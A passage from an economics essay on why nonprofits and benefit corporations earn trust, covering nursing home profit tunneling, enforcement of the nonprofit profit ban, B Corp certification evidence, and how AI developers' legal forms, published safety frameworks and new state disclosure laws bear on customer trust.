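| Unmet demand for public goods | No change | Little change | Falls if companies find a way to charge |
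| Managers who value output or quality | Rises if nonprofits are better | Rises somewhat | Falls, because founders give up more cash |
| Doctors' control | No change | Rises somewhat | Rises, because doctors have more to gain |
| Donated labour | No change | Rises somewhat | Falls, because managers give up more cash |
| Purposeful enterprise | Little change | Little change | Moves from ordinary nonprofits to foundation control |

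Under most of the theories, higher taxes help nonprofits, so the tax studies cannot rule out contract failure. Evidence about buyers' information distinguishes the theories better, and the fall in the nonprofit share of nursing homes supports Hansmann's theory. The hospital conversions instead support the tax and doctors' control theories, because nonprofits lost ground when profits fell, as those theories predict.

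The evidence for contract failure is strongest in nursing homes, though managers' own concern for care probably matters there too. Few patients know who owns a hospital or choose it for that reason, so tax exemption, doctors' control and the capital that old nonprofits already own are more convincing explanations for nonprofit hospitals than contract failure. In childcare, subsidies and parents' wish for control explain much of the nonprofit share, and parents' difficulty in checking quality explains some of the rest.

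Charities and public radio fit Weisbrod's theory combined with Hansmann's account of donors, while donated labour helps to explain charities that rely on volunteers. Universities are harder to match to one explanation. Only about 700 of nearly 4,000 American post-secondary institutions are for-profit, even though applicants can consult detailed rankings. Hwang and Lund take this as evidence for purpose, but rankings are a poor guide to how well a university teaches, and gifts and tax exemption also help nonprofit universities survive. The best explanation for the foundations that own manufacturers is the founder's wish to control the company after death. Purpose may help such a company succeed, but the Danish evidence suggests that the company also needs a board that watches profit closely.

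## How the profit ban is evaded, enforced and undone

Contract failure theory and several rival theories assume that the people who control a nonprofit cannot take its profits. In practice, these people can get around the ban in several ways, each of which raises d, the value to the founder of a dollar of profit in Glaeser and Shleifer's model.

### Pay, perks and rent

The simplest way to take profit is as salary, since the law allows reasonable pay. Hansmann noted in 1981 that federal tax law forbade most nonprofits only from making excessive payments to insiders, so all but the most blatant cases became arguments about what the work was worth. Travel, meals and other perks raise the same difficulty, since some are genuine costs of the job.

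Larger sums can leave a nonprofit through a contract with a company its managers own. Hansmann described a doctor and his wife in New York whose property firm built a nursing home. The couple set up a nonprofit to run the home, joined its board, became its salaried administrators and had it rent the building from their firm. The rent per bed was 60% above the maximum that the state and the nursing home association had agreed for Medicaid. State officials found that the home budgeted too little for food and nursing.

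This arrangement was not clearly illegal. Many states had borrowed their rule from business corporations, which allows a deal with an insider if the other directors approve it knowing of the conflict, or if its terms are fair. The state would have had to prove the rent unfair, and even then the couple might only have had to lower it to a normal, still profitable level. Hansmann wanted a flat ban on such deals, which federal law already imposed on private foundations. Critics could object that a ban would block helpful deals, such as a director's firm selling furniture on easy credit to a struggling day care centre. He replied that the firm could instead guarantee a loan from another shop, which would be a gift.

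Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, measured how much money leaves Illinois nursing homes through companies with the same owners. A high rent may reflect an expensive building rather than overcharging, so they compared each home's costs before and after it began paying a related company, using homes that had not done so as a control group. Because the building and the people in charge stayed the same, a sudden jump in costs was probably a mark-up.

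Homes that began renting from a related company spent $1,744 more per bed each year on property, and those that began paying a related management company spent $1,124 more on management. A 100-bed home that did both would spend about $287,000 more a year, nearly three times what the manager in the earlier example saved by dropping a night aide. Gandhi and Olenski estimate that mark-ups hid 68% of the industry's profits in 2019.

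These estimates show how well the method works, but they do not measure how often nonprofits use it. The homes that used related companies were more often for-profit, and for-profit owners have other reasons to hide profits, such as lobbying for higher Medicaid rates and protecting assets from lawsuits. The Empire Center's *Following the Money* reports that 72% of for-profit homes in New York did business with related companies in 2020. Another 49 nonprofit homes reported payments to related organisations, but all of that money went to nonprofit parents or health systems. A nonprofit parent can still overpay its executives, but it cannot pass the money to shareholders.

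To guard against inflated charges, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limits what a nursing home can claim for buying from a related company. *United States' Nursing Home Finances* (Harrington, Mollot and colleagues, 2024) explains that the home may count as a cost only what the related company itself spent, up to the market price. The rule doesn't stop the home from paying more. The study found that non-government nursing homes paid related organisations $11.23 billion in 2019 and reported $1.95 billion of it as disallowed.

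### Who can enforce the ban

State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban, and most have few staff to do it. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed state charity offices in 2013 and 2014 and counted about 355 staff across 48 states and other jurisdictions. In 31% of the jurisdictions, the work amounted to less than one full-time post. Offices most often pursued fundraising abuses, which 62% named as a common area of enforcement, while 36% named governance.

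The survey recorded which methods the offices used, but not how often they used them. Nearly all wrote to organisations about problems, and 85% resolved some cases informally. Cindy Lott, who led the study, told Nonprofit Quarterly that nobody knows the extent of enforcement, because officials prefer to correct a charity quietly and many cases never reach a court or the press. A state that files no lawsuits may therefore still be enforcing the ban, but buyers can't tell from quiet corrections whether the ban is working.

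The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, can revoke a nonprofit's tax exemption if insiders take its profits. *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), reports that the IRS oversees about 1.9 million exempt organisations and revoked 44 exemptions after an examination in fiscal 2025, for violations of every kind. The IRS had revoked 94 in 2021 and 141 in 2023. Almost 57,000 other organisations lost their exemption automatically in 2025 because they had filed no return for three years.

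Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) reports that examinations of the main nonprofit tax returns rose by 33% in fiscal 2025, after falling in seven of the previous eight years. The law firm links the rise to the Trump administration's interest in exempt organisations, while the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) attributes it to new staff. The IRS still examined 15% fewer exempt organisations than in 2021. The rise may not last, because departures since January 2025 have cut the workforce of the IRS's exempt-organisations division by about 32%.

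Hospitals get more regular attention because the law requires the IRS to review every charitable hospital at least once every three years. Agents review each hospital's benefits to the community without contacting the hospital. In 2023 the IRS cut the questionnaire agents fill in from 207 questions to 17. Agents referred 64 hospitals for examination in 2022 and none in 2023.

Hansmann thought the IRS was poorly suited to enforcing the ban. Its main aim is to raise revenue, and stopping a manager from overpaying herself raises little. Revoking a nonprofit's tax exemption punishes its patients or pupils along with the manager. Since 1996 the IRS has been able to tax the insider who receives an excessive payment from a charity. This penalty is better targeted, but the IRS still has to find the payment and prove that it was too high.

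Customers usually cannot enforce the ban. A resident injured by neglect can sue over her injury, but she generally cannot sue the trustees for paying themselves too much rent. Courts took this rule from the law of charitable trusts, in which only the attorney general could normally bring such a case. Courts denied donors the right to sue partly because a gift is final, and denied it to beneficiaries for fear of many harassing lawsuits.

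Wisconsin's experience gives little support to that fear. From 1945 the state let any ten donors or beneficiaries sue to enforce a charitable trust if the attorney general refused to act. Hansmann found no reported case of them using this right before the state apparently replaced the law in 1969. Customers have little incentive to sue, because any money they recover goes back to the organisation. In New York and California, members of a nonprofit can sue, but many nonprofits have no members or choose who counts as one.

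Some courts have made exceptions to the general rule. In 1973 a federal court in Washington allowed patients of a nonprofit hospital to sue its trustees for mismanagement and self-dealing, and the patients eventually won. Four years later, Alabama's supreme court gave the students and staff of a private college a similar right. Hansmann hoped more courts would follow.

### The Hershey Trust's abandoned sale

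Pennsylvania's attorney general did act against the Hershey Trust, which controls the chocolate maker Hershey and funds a school for needy children. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would diversify the trust's investments by selling its controlling stake. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company.

The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. He feared that the sale would cost the local community jobs and tax revenue, according to Levy's *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*. A court granted a temporary injunction, and the trustees soon abandoned the plan. The judge later ordered them to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future attempt to sell, PLANSPONSOR reported in *Judge Slams Hershey Trust*.

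*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) uses Hershey's share price to estimate the cost of stopping the sale. The price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when the trustees announced their plan and fell to $65.00 when they dropped it. After adjusting for wider market movements, Klick and Sitkoff attribute a rise of over 25% to the announcement and a fall of nearly 12% to the cancellation. They conclude that the intervention destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth and preserved about $850 million of agency costs at the trust.

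The share price is good evidence of what shareholders lost, but it doesn't account for the jobs Fisher worried about. If a buyer had planned to save money by closing factories, part of the shareholders' gain would have been a loss to Hershey's workers. Klick and Sitkoff's claim that society as a whole was worse off is therefore weaker. Their criticism on behalf of the school is harder to answer, because an attorney general is supposed to protect a charity's purpose, and the school's money remained concentrated in one company for the benefit of the town. In 2016, Hershey still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments (Fortune 2016).

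The proceeds of the sale would have gone to the trust, so the sale did not threaten the ban on taking profit. Directors' pay did raise that issue, and the state dealt with it more slowly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* reported that the trust had paid its directors $6.9 million over three years and had also paid for costly travel, meals and hotels. The attorney general's office alleged "apparent violations" of a 2013 agreement and announced another reform agreement in July 2016. Elected officials probably have more to gain from saving a town's factory than from disputing directors' pay and expenses.

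### How a nonprofit becomes a for-profit

A nonprofit can convert without breaking the ban if it sells its business for a fair price and the money stays in charity. Suppose the board of a 100-bed nursing home wants to sell to a for-profit company. An appraiser values the home at $10 million, in line with the roughly $100,000 a bed that Gandhi and Olenski cite for recent acquisitions. Depending on the state, the board then notifies the attorney general or seeks approval from a court or regulator. The buyer pays the $10 million, the board repays $4 million of debt, and the remaining $6 million goes to another charity, perhaps a new foundation. The founder gets none of it, but the new owners may keep the home's future profits.

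A low valuation is the easiest way for value to leave the charity. If the board accepts $7 million, the charity receives only $3 million and the buyer gains the other $3 million. The managers may willingly accept too little if the buyer has promised them shares or well-paid jobs, or if they are the buyers themselves. Gandhi and Olenski found that related companies in Illinois bought nursing home property for an average of $54,396 per bed less than it was worth. The same people usually controlled both sides of those deals, so nobody had a reason to hold out for a better price.

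Regulators may not hear of a sale in time to question the valuation. In Lott and colleagues' survey, 43% of jurisdictions required notice to the attorney general of a merger, the highest share for any type of transaction. Voluntary dissolutions followed at 41% and sales of assets at 33%.

Insiders can also take the proceeds when a nonprofit closes or is sold. In 1981 many states let nonprofits that were not charities distribute their assets to their members when they closed, which Hansmann called "an enormous loophole". The founders of a family counselling service could make themselves its only members, build up profits for several years, then close it and share the money. They could also sell the business to a new nonprofit they controlled and start again. Federal tax rules prevent this for charities with 501(c)(3) status, which must dedicate their assets permanently to an exempt purpose.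 But a foundation that receives the proceeds of a sale can still overpay its own directors.

Few nonprofit nursing homes convert to for-profit ownership. Prusynski, Humbert and Mroz (2023), in *Skilled Nursing Facility Changes in Ownership and Short-Stay Medicare Patient Outcomes*, studied 11,004 American facilities from 2016 to 2019. Of the 1,459 that changed owners, 93 went from nonprofit to for-profit. The sample included about 2,400 nonprofits, so roughly 1% of them converted each year.

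Prusynski and colleagues found no significant change in patients' outcomes after these conversions, but they had too few cases to rule out a substantial effect. In the short term, the share of patients who successfully returned home could have fallen or risen by about five percentage points. The researchers also adjusted for staffing, which could hide harm that new owners caused by cutting staff.

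### What the chance of conversion does to the promise

Even a nonprofit that never converts may give worse care if its founder expects to convert it. Glaeser and Shleifer did not calculate this effect, but it is easy to add to the earlier nursing home example. Let p be the probability that the founder will eventually be able to take today's profit in cash. A dollar of profit is then worth a full dollar to her with probability p, and d otherwise, so its expected value is

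p + (1 − p)d = d + p(1 − d).

With d at 0.8 and p at 0.5, the expected value is 0.9. The founder's shading in the example is the square of this value, so it rises from 0.64 to 0.81, compared with 1 in a for-profit. When m is 3, families who understood the risk would pay $570 more for the nonprofit than for the for-profit, instead of $1,080 more. Families unaware of the risk would overpay by $510.

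The calculation assumes that the founder gets all of today's profit when the home converts. If the buyer pays a fair price and the money goes to charity, she gets none of it, however likely the conversion is. So p should be read as the chance of conversion multiplied by the share of the profit she would get. If she puts the chance of conversion at 50% and expects to get half of the profit if the home converts, p is 0.25 and her shading is about 0.72. The prospect of an honest valuation can therefore protect residents years before any sale.

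The danger from conversion is small for a typical nursing home. At a conversion rate of 1% a year, a home has about a 10% chance of converting within ten years, and even if all the profit escaped the ban, shading would rise only from 0.64 to 0.67. But homes in financial trouble convert more often, and a founder has much more to gain from conversion if the business has become extremely valuable, as OpenAI had before its recapitalisation.

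## Do benefit corporations and B Corps earn trust or higher prices?

Unlike a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation (PBC) may pay out its profit as dividends. People often confuse this legal form with B Corp certification, a private label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its standards. A company can be a PBC without the label, but B Lab requires Delaware corporations that use the label to become PBCs or adopt a similar form, as Morrison & Foerster's *Capital markets embrace a novel corporate form* explains.

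### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name at least one public benefit, such as a medical or environmental one. The directors must balance this benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The law does not say how much weight each should get. Suppose a nursing home organised as a PBC drops an aide from the night shift and pays its owners the $100,000 it saves. Its directors have done their duty if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of sound judgment could have approved.

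The residents cannot sue to enforce this duty, because the directors do not owe it to them. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Shareholders in a $1 billion company therefore need a $2 million stake if it is listed and a $20 million stake if it is not.

A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the goals and the standards for measuring them. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require it.

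The status is also easy to drop. Delaware used to require two-thirds of shareholders to approve a change of status, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's documents set a higher threshold, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Shareholders who drop the status keep the whole business, whereas a charity that converts to a for-profit must keep the value of its business in charitable use.

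A company can write stronger promises into its charter. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that are or were listed on a stock exchange, excluding shell companies created to merge with another business, with those of similar ordinary companies. Some PBCs had several provisions that reinforced their commitment, and others had none. PBCs with more experienced law firms were more likely to have such provisions, so Dammann thinks the form is still developing and advises regulators not to tighten the rules yet. For now, a customer would have to read a PBC's charter to learn how strong its commitment is.

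In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder who can pay herself dividends has a d of 1. A selfish PBC founder would therefore cut quality as much as any other selfish for-profit owner, unless the duty to balance interests penalized her for it. In the earlier nursing home example, a for-profit founder who cared only a little about quality cut it slightly less than a selfish nonprofit founder did. A legal duty that reliably deterred cuts as much as that small concern did would protect residents about as well as the ban on taking profit. Delaware's duty is unlikely to do so, because a founder who owns all the shares is the only person who could sue to enforce it.

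### When a flexible form could do better

The PBC's looseness may have a benefit. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak argued in *Profit with Purpose?* (2017) that a social enterprise, a business with both profit and social goals, can do better than a pure for-profit or a pure nonprofit. Its manager can decide case by case which goal comes first.

Suppose a company has one mobile eye clinic. Each month it can send the clinic to a rich suburb, where it earns a profit, or to poor villages, where it helps patients who cannot pay. The values in the table are invented and are in thousands of dollars. A dollar of profit counts the same as a dollar's worth of benefit to patients. The two kinds of month are equally common.

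| How the company decides | Months when the villages need the clinic most | Months when the suburb pays best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the suburb | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Always the villages | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| A manager who cares about both decides | 80 | 50 | 65 |

The founder could write the best policy into a contract if a court could tell the two kinds of month apart. If it can't, she has to rely on the manager to follow that policy, and a manager who cares only about profit would always choose the suburb. For flexibility to beat a strict rule of serving the villages, the chance of getting a manager who cares about more than profit must be above about 43%.

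The example is unfair to nonprofits, which can also visit the suburb and spend the profit on the villages later. The hybrid's clearer advantage is that it can sell shares to buy a second clinic. But investors, staff and customers still need a way to tell which managers care, and B Corp certification is an attempt to provide one.

### What the B Corp label tells buyers

For years, B Lab awarded its label by points. A company answered a long questionnaire about matters such as governance, workers and the environment, and B Lab checked the answers if the company scored at least 80 out of 200. Companies that passed paid an annual fee, changed their charters to take account of everyone they affected, and had to recertify every three years. Most applicants scored below 80, and Retail Brew (2025) reports a median of 50.9. But no single area had a minimum score, as Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp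 certification requirements and makes significant changes* points out, so a company could make up for a poor environmental record by treating its staff well.

B Lab announced new standards in 2025 that replaced the points with minimum requirements in seven areas, including human rights, fair work and climate action. B Lab asks more of large companies than of small ones, and it excludes companies that earn 1% or more of their revenue from industries such as tobacco, weapons or gambling. All applicants must now meet the new standards, and an outside firm verifies their answers, according to B Lab UK's *The new B Lab Standards (V2)*.

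The change followed a long dispute over who deserved the label. In 2022 B Lab certified Nestlé's coffee brand Nespresso. Two years earlier, Nespresso had faced accusations that some of its suppliers in Guatemala employed young children, according to the BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*. Nespresso said at the time that it did not tolerate child labour and would act immediately. A group of certified companies, mostly coffee brands, protested to B Lab in an open letter. One of them, the soap maker Dr. Bronner's, warned B Lab privately in January 2023 that it would probably leave if the standards did not change, according to Progressive Grocer's *Dr. Bronner's Soap Brand to Dump B Corp Certification*.

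Dr. Bronner's (2025) announced in February that it was dropping its B Corp certification. It had scored 206.7, the highest score ever and above the nominal maximum. Nespresso had scored about 84 but could print the same logo on its packaging. Dr. Bronner's wanted B Lab to require large multinationals to have all their major supply chains certified by credible outside schemes, because farming and processing can do far more harm than anything at a company's headquarters. In the Los Angeles Times' *B Corp certification process questioned from inside its ranks* (2023), Nestlé's head of public affairs said that Nespresso was improving its farming and recycling.

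Nespresso openly passed the test that B Lab had set, so it was not a for-profit in disguise. But a pass-or-fail label does not distinguish among the companies that pass. Although B Lab has now raised its standard, it has also abolished the scores that let a careful buyer tell a company with 84 points from one with 206.7.

A company far above the certification threshold therefore gains little from the label, especially if customers already know its name. Dr. Bronner's describes itself as North America's top-selling natural soap brand, and its exit from B Corp certification fits the eBay evidence that experienced sellers gained least from charity pledges. Other brands may also have decided that the label gains them little. Euromonitor's *Sustainability claims unpacked* found that the number of beauty and personal care products advertising B Corp status online fell by more than 6,000 between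 the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, the sharpest fall in any industry, though a few large brands could account for much of the drop.

### What people say they would pay

Most North Americans have not heard of B Corp certification. B Lab U.S. & Canada's *B Corp Brand Awareness in 2024* (2025) reports that 37% of the more than 2,200 people surveyed had. Of those, 57% thought it very or extremely rigorous, and half said they would be willing to switch to a B Corp's product, which is about 18% of everyone surveyed. B Lab has an interest in good results, and people who remember a label probably like it more than others do.

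Experiments suggest that the B Corp logo does little until buyers know what it means. In an online questionnaire for the Portuguese student thesis *A sustentabilidade como estratégia*, sustainability labels had no direct effect on what people said they would pay. After reading an explanation of B Corps, people said they would pay significantly more for the B Corp product. *The Importance of Relative Customer-Based Label Equity When Signaling Sustainability and Health* similarly found that people would pay more for fish fillets when the label had a better standing with customers.

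The explanation in the thesis may have worked partly because it showed people which answer the researcher hoped for. People also overstate how ethically they shop. Dammann cites a survey in which 65% said they intended to buy sustainable products but only 26% said they did, and even that figure is self-reported. The eBay study is better evidence of real spending because buyers actually bid about 4% more, but they were responding to a charity pledge, not an audit of the seller.

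### Sales after certification

Sales figures show how much customers spent in total, but not whether they paid more for each item. *The Impact of B Corp Certification on Growth* (Paelman, Van Cauwenberge and Vander Bauwhede, 2021) matched 129 European companies certified between 2013 and 2018 with 129 uncertified companies. Each pair came from the same country and industry and had similar size, age and debt. The paper then compared how much growth changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if annual growth rose from 10% to 14% at certified companies and from 10% to 11% at their matches, the method would attribute three percentage points to certification (these figures are invented).

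Revenue growth rose significantly after certification compared with the matched companies, and the effect was larger the longer a company had held the label. The two groups' growth had not been diverging before certification, which makes it less likely that B Lab was certifying companies whose growth was already rising. But a company might apply for the label in the same year that it hires a marketing director or opens an online shop, and the estimated effect of the label would then include the effect of that change.

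Paelman and colleagues also excluded each company's figures for the years after it gave up its certification. If companies that gained little from certification were more likely to let it lapse, those left in the later years would mainly be the ones that had benefited. This could account for some of the growth in the effect over time.

Parker and colleagues, whom Paelman and colleagues cite, instead found slower growth in the first year among small and young companies, perhaps because the audit distracted managers. *The Role of B Corp Certification in Uncertain Times*, a research review by Podrecca, Cantele and Orzes (2026), lists several studies that found faster revenue growth and two that found a slowdown. It also lists five that found no significant effect on profitability and one that suggested a negative effect.

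The profitability results count against a large price premium. If customers paid much more for the same product, profits should rise unless the cost of meeting the standards absorbed the extra revenue. For a company that cares about its purpose, breaking even on higher standards may still be a good outcome. Podrecca and colleagues' own study found that Italian B Corps did better financially than similar companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The benefit was greater for companies with prior experience of other certifications, which suggests that good management explains part of it.

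B Lab's own comparisons are less informative. B Lab UK's *B Corps outperforming ordinary businesses, new data shows* compares the growth that small and medium-sized B Corps report with national statistics. B Corps tend to be young, and young companies usually grow faster with or without a label.

### What investors pay

Investors accept public benefit corporations (PBCs) but do not seem to pay extra for them. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) identified 295 Delaware PBCs that raised more than $2.5 billion in early-stage money between 2013 and 2019, much of it from ordinary profit-seeking venture capital funds. Their funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of comparable start-ups, and the paper concluded that PBC status was probably a secondary factor in investors' decisions. Round size does not show how highly investors valued these companies, since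 a company may raise less because it needs less.

PBCs that sold to consumers raised more money on average than other PBCs. That could mean investors expect customers to reward PBC status or, as critics suspect, that some companies adopt it mainly for marketing.

Shares in some PBCs rose sharply when they went public. Murray's *Stakeholders Incorporated* reports that the insurer Lemonade doubled in value to $3 billion on its first morning of trading in 2020, and Morrison & Foerster report a 60% jump for the egg producer Vital Farms. Shares in ordinary companies often jump on their first day too, and a jump shows only that the company sold its shares for less than investors would have paid.

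In *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, Glambosky, Jory and Ngo (2023) studied 163 listed companies whose chief executives had signed a 2019 pledge to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. The companies' share prices rose around the day of the announcement, even though the pledge changed neither their legal form nor their directors' legal duties. Investors may have expected the pledge to please customers, or doubted that it would cost them anything.

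### Form, audit or reputation?

The legal form is the least likely source of any premium. Customers see a logo on the packet but rarely see the charter, and the duty in the charter gives them no right to sue. Paelman and colleagues' results are also more likely to reflect the label than the legal form, because few European countries had a form like the PBC when most of the companies they studied gained certification. Part of the benefit may have come from the audit, which could raise sales by making companies reorganise themselves, even if no customer noticed the logo.

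Nobody has cleanly separated the label's effect from that of the reputation a company had before it applied. Comparing Dr. Bronner's sales before and after it removed the logo would be a useful test, since its soap and name stayed the same. Certification probably helps some lesser-known companies sell more, but most of the evidence that it lets them charge more is still what people say they would pay.

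## Who relies on AI developers' safety claims, and what they can check

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models through public benefit corporations, with a nonprofit foundation or a trust holding power over the board. These arrangements can win business in the way Hansmann described only if someone who deals with the developer cannot check its safety claims and would lose something if they were false. That person must also know about the legal form and be free to choose a developer because of it.

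The table applies these conditions to six groups. Many of the entries are inferences, because surveys rarely ask about legal form.

| Group | What it cannot check | What it could lose | Knows the legal form? | Could pay for a better one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Who reads their conversations, how well the developer tested the model | Privacy, or money and health after bad advice | Rarely | Yes, by changing subscription |
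| Business customers | Data leaks, failures in rare situations | Confidential data, a service they depend on | If they ask | Yes, and they can negotiate terms |
| Government buyers | How a model will behave in an unusual mission | Security, failed operations | Yes | Yes, and they can demand access |
| Researchers seeking a job | Whether managers keep safety promises under pressure | Years spent on work they come to regret | Usually | Yes, by accepting lower pay |
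| Donors | What their gift adds, whether the mission will last | The purpose of the gift | Yes | Yes, but few gifts are large enough to matter |
| Investors | Risks that managers have not disclosed | Their stake | Yes | Yes, by accepting a lower return |

No developer sells the same model under two legal forms, so customers cannot pay for the legal form separately from the model. A customer who prefers Anthropic may be responding to its conduct, its brand or the quality of its product, and the preference alone does not show which.

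### What outsiders can check now

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. A company passed a test only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

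Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The table shows the eight companies that appear in both studies.

| Developer | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
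| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| All companies in the study | 53% (mean of 16) | 18% (median of 12) |

The two studies cover too few companies to separate the effect of legal form from the effect of founders who were worried about safety in the first place. OpenAI and Anthropic came top in both, as we would expect if their legal forms made them more careful. But Google and Microsoft, which are ordinary companies, scored within ten points of OpenAI on the White House commitments. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. xAI also incorporated as a public benefit corporation, according to Fortune (2025), and its framework scored only 16%.

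Both studies measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to protect them, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, which is too high for eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%.) A company may have good reason to publish little about its defences, since the details could help a thief. Customers therefore have to take most claims about security on trust.

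The frameworks are also vaguely worded. Most developers write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and they define the risks they will tolerate with words like "severe" or "acceptable". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. An outsider who suspected a breach would struggle to prove it. Specific promises are easier to check. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its test results, so people noticed when it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

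Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment without judging the commitment's quality. They worked at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42. That framework came third, with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

To outsiders, a developer that manages risk well but publishes little looks much like one that does not manage it at all. *Unmitigated?* (2026) describes the same problem among the world's largest companies. Most acknowledge no AI risks in public, and those that do gain little credit and may attract criticism. A careful company therefore has a weak incentive to be open unless the law requires it.

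### Will reporting and audit laws replace legal form?

American states have begun to require AI developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers, which could help outsiders a good deal because employees, unlike customers, see what happens before a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

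The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Fining developers for violating their own frameworks may also reward vague promises, because a promise that a company "may consider" delaying a model after a failed test is much harder to break than a promise that it "will" do so.

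Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a developer ran a test and what the result was, which would make some hidden quality verifiable. But if auditors mainly compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, a developer with a weak framework will pass easily. As with nursing home ratings, developers might also put more effort into what auditors examine and less into everything else.

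Audits are likely to replace a developer's legal form as a reason for trust wherever a framework names a specific test or safeguard. Legal form could still give some reason for trust in decisions that no framework settles in advance, such as whether to hold back a profitable model because of an ambiguous warning sign. But few consumers seem to trust developers because of their legal form in the first place, so audits would have little of that trust to replace among consumers.

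### What consumers know and what they trust

Many Americans do not recognise the companies' names, let alone know their charters. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 registered voters, in which 74% had heard of OpenAI and 47% had heard of Anthropic. Only 1.8% claimed to know a made-up company, which indicates that few respondents were ticking boxes at random.

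In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults gave spoken answers to open questions. Most knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, surveillance, privacy and whether a company put profit before the public good. The last concern is close to Hansmann's idea, but it is a judgement about a company's behaviour, which people can make without knowing whether any law limits its profit.

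Trust seems to come mostly from using the product. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey that asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to rank providers by how much they trusted them, mainly with personal information. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% put Anthropic's Claude above OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 66% put it above Google's Gemini. People who had heard of an assistant but did not use it ranked them differently.

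| Assistant | Share of non-users who ranked it among their three most trusted |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54% |
| Claude | 41% |

Non-users favoured Gemini over Claude and ChatGPT, probably because they knew Google's name best. This suggests that legal form is not an important source of trust, since anyone can find out a developer's legal form without using its product, and Gemini, unlike the other two, comes from an ordinary for-profit company. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it in their top three. Zou could not tell whether using Claude had made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to sign up.

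Satisfaction with the product does not fully explain this trust. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app store reviews, found that Claude had the lowest average rating of the assistants compared, at 3.19 stars, while ChatGPT had 3.86 and Microsoft's Copilot had 3.99. People who write reviews are not typical users, but the results suggest that someone can be annoyed with an assistant and still trust its developer with their data.

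Consumers say they would pay for protection they cannot check. Zou asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions, and their choices implied that a guarantee against employees reading their conversations was worth $11.20 a month, while a guarantee against training models on them was worth only $2.97. A real user must decide whether to believe such guarantees. If she thought there was a 50% chance that the company would keep the one about employees, she might pay $5.60 for it. A legal form that raised her confidence to 75% would then be worth another $2.80 a month to her. That is noticeable beside a $20 subscription, but she would have to know about the legal form and understand why it mattered. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, which is much easier to find out than what a developer's legal form implies.

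### How customers responded to the Pentagon dispute

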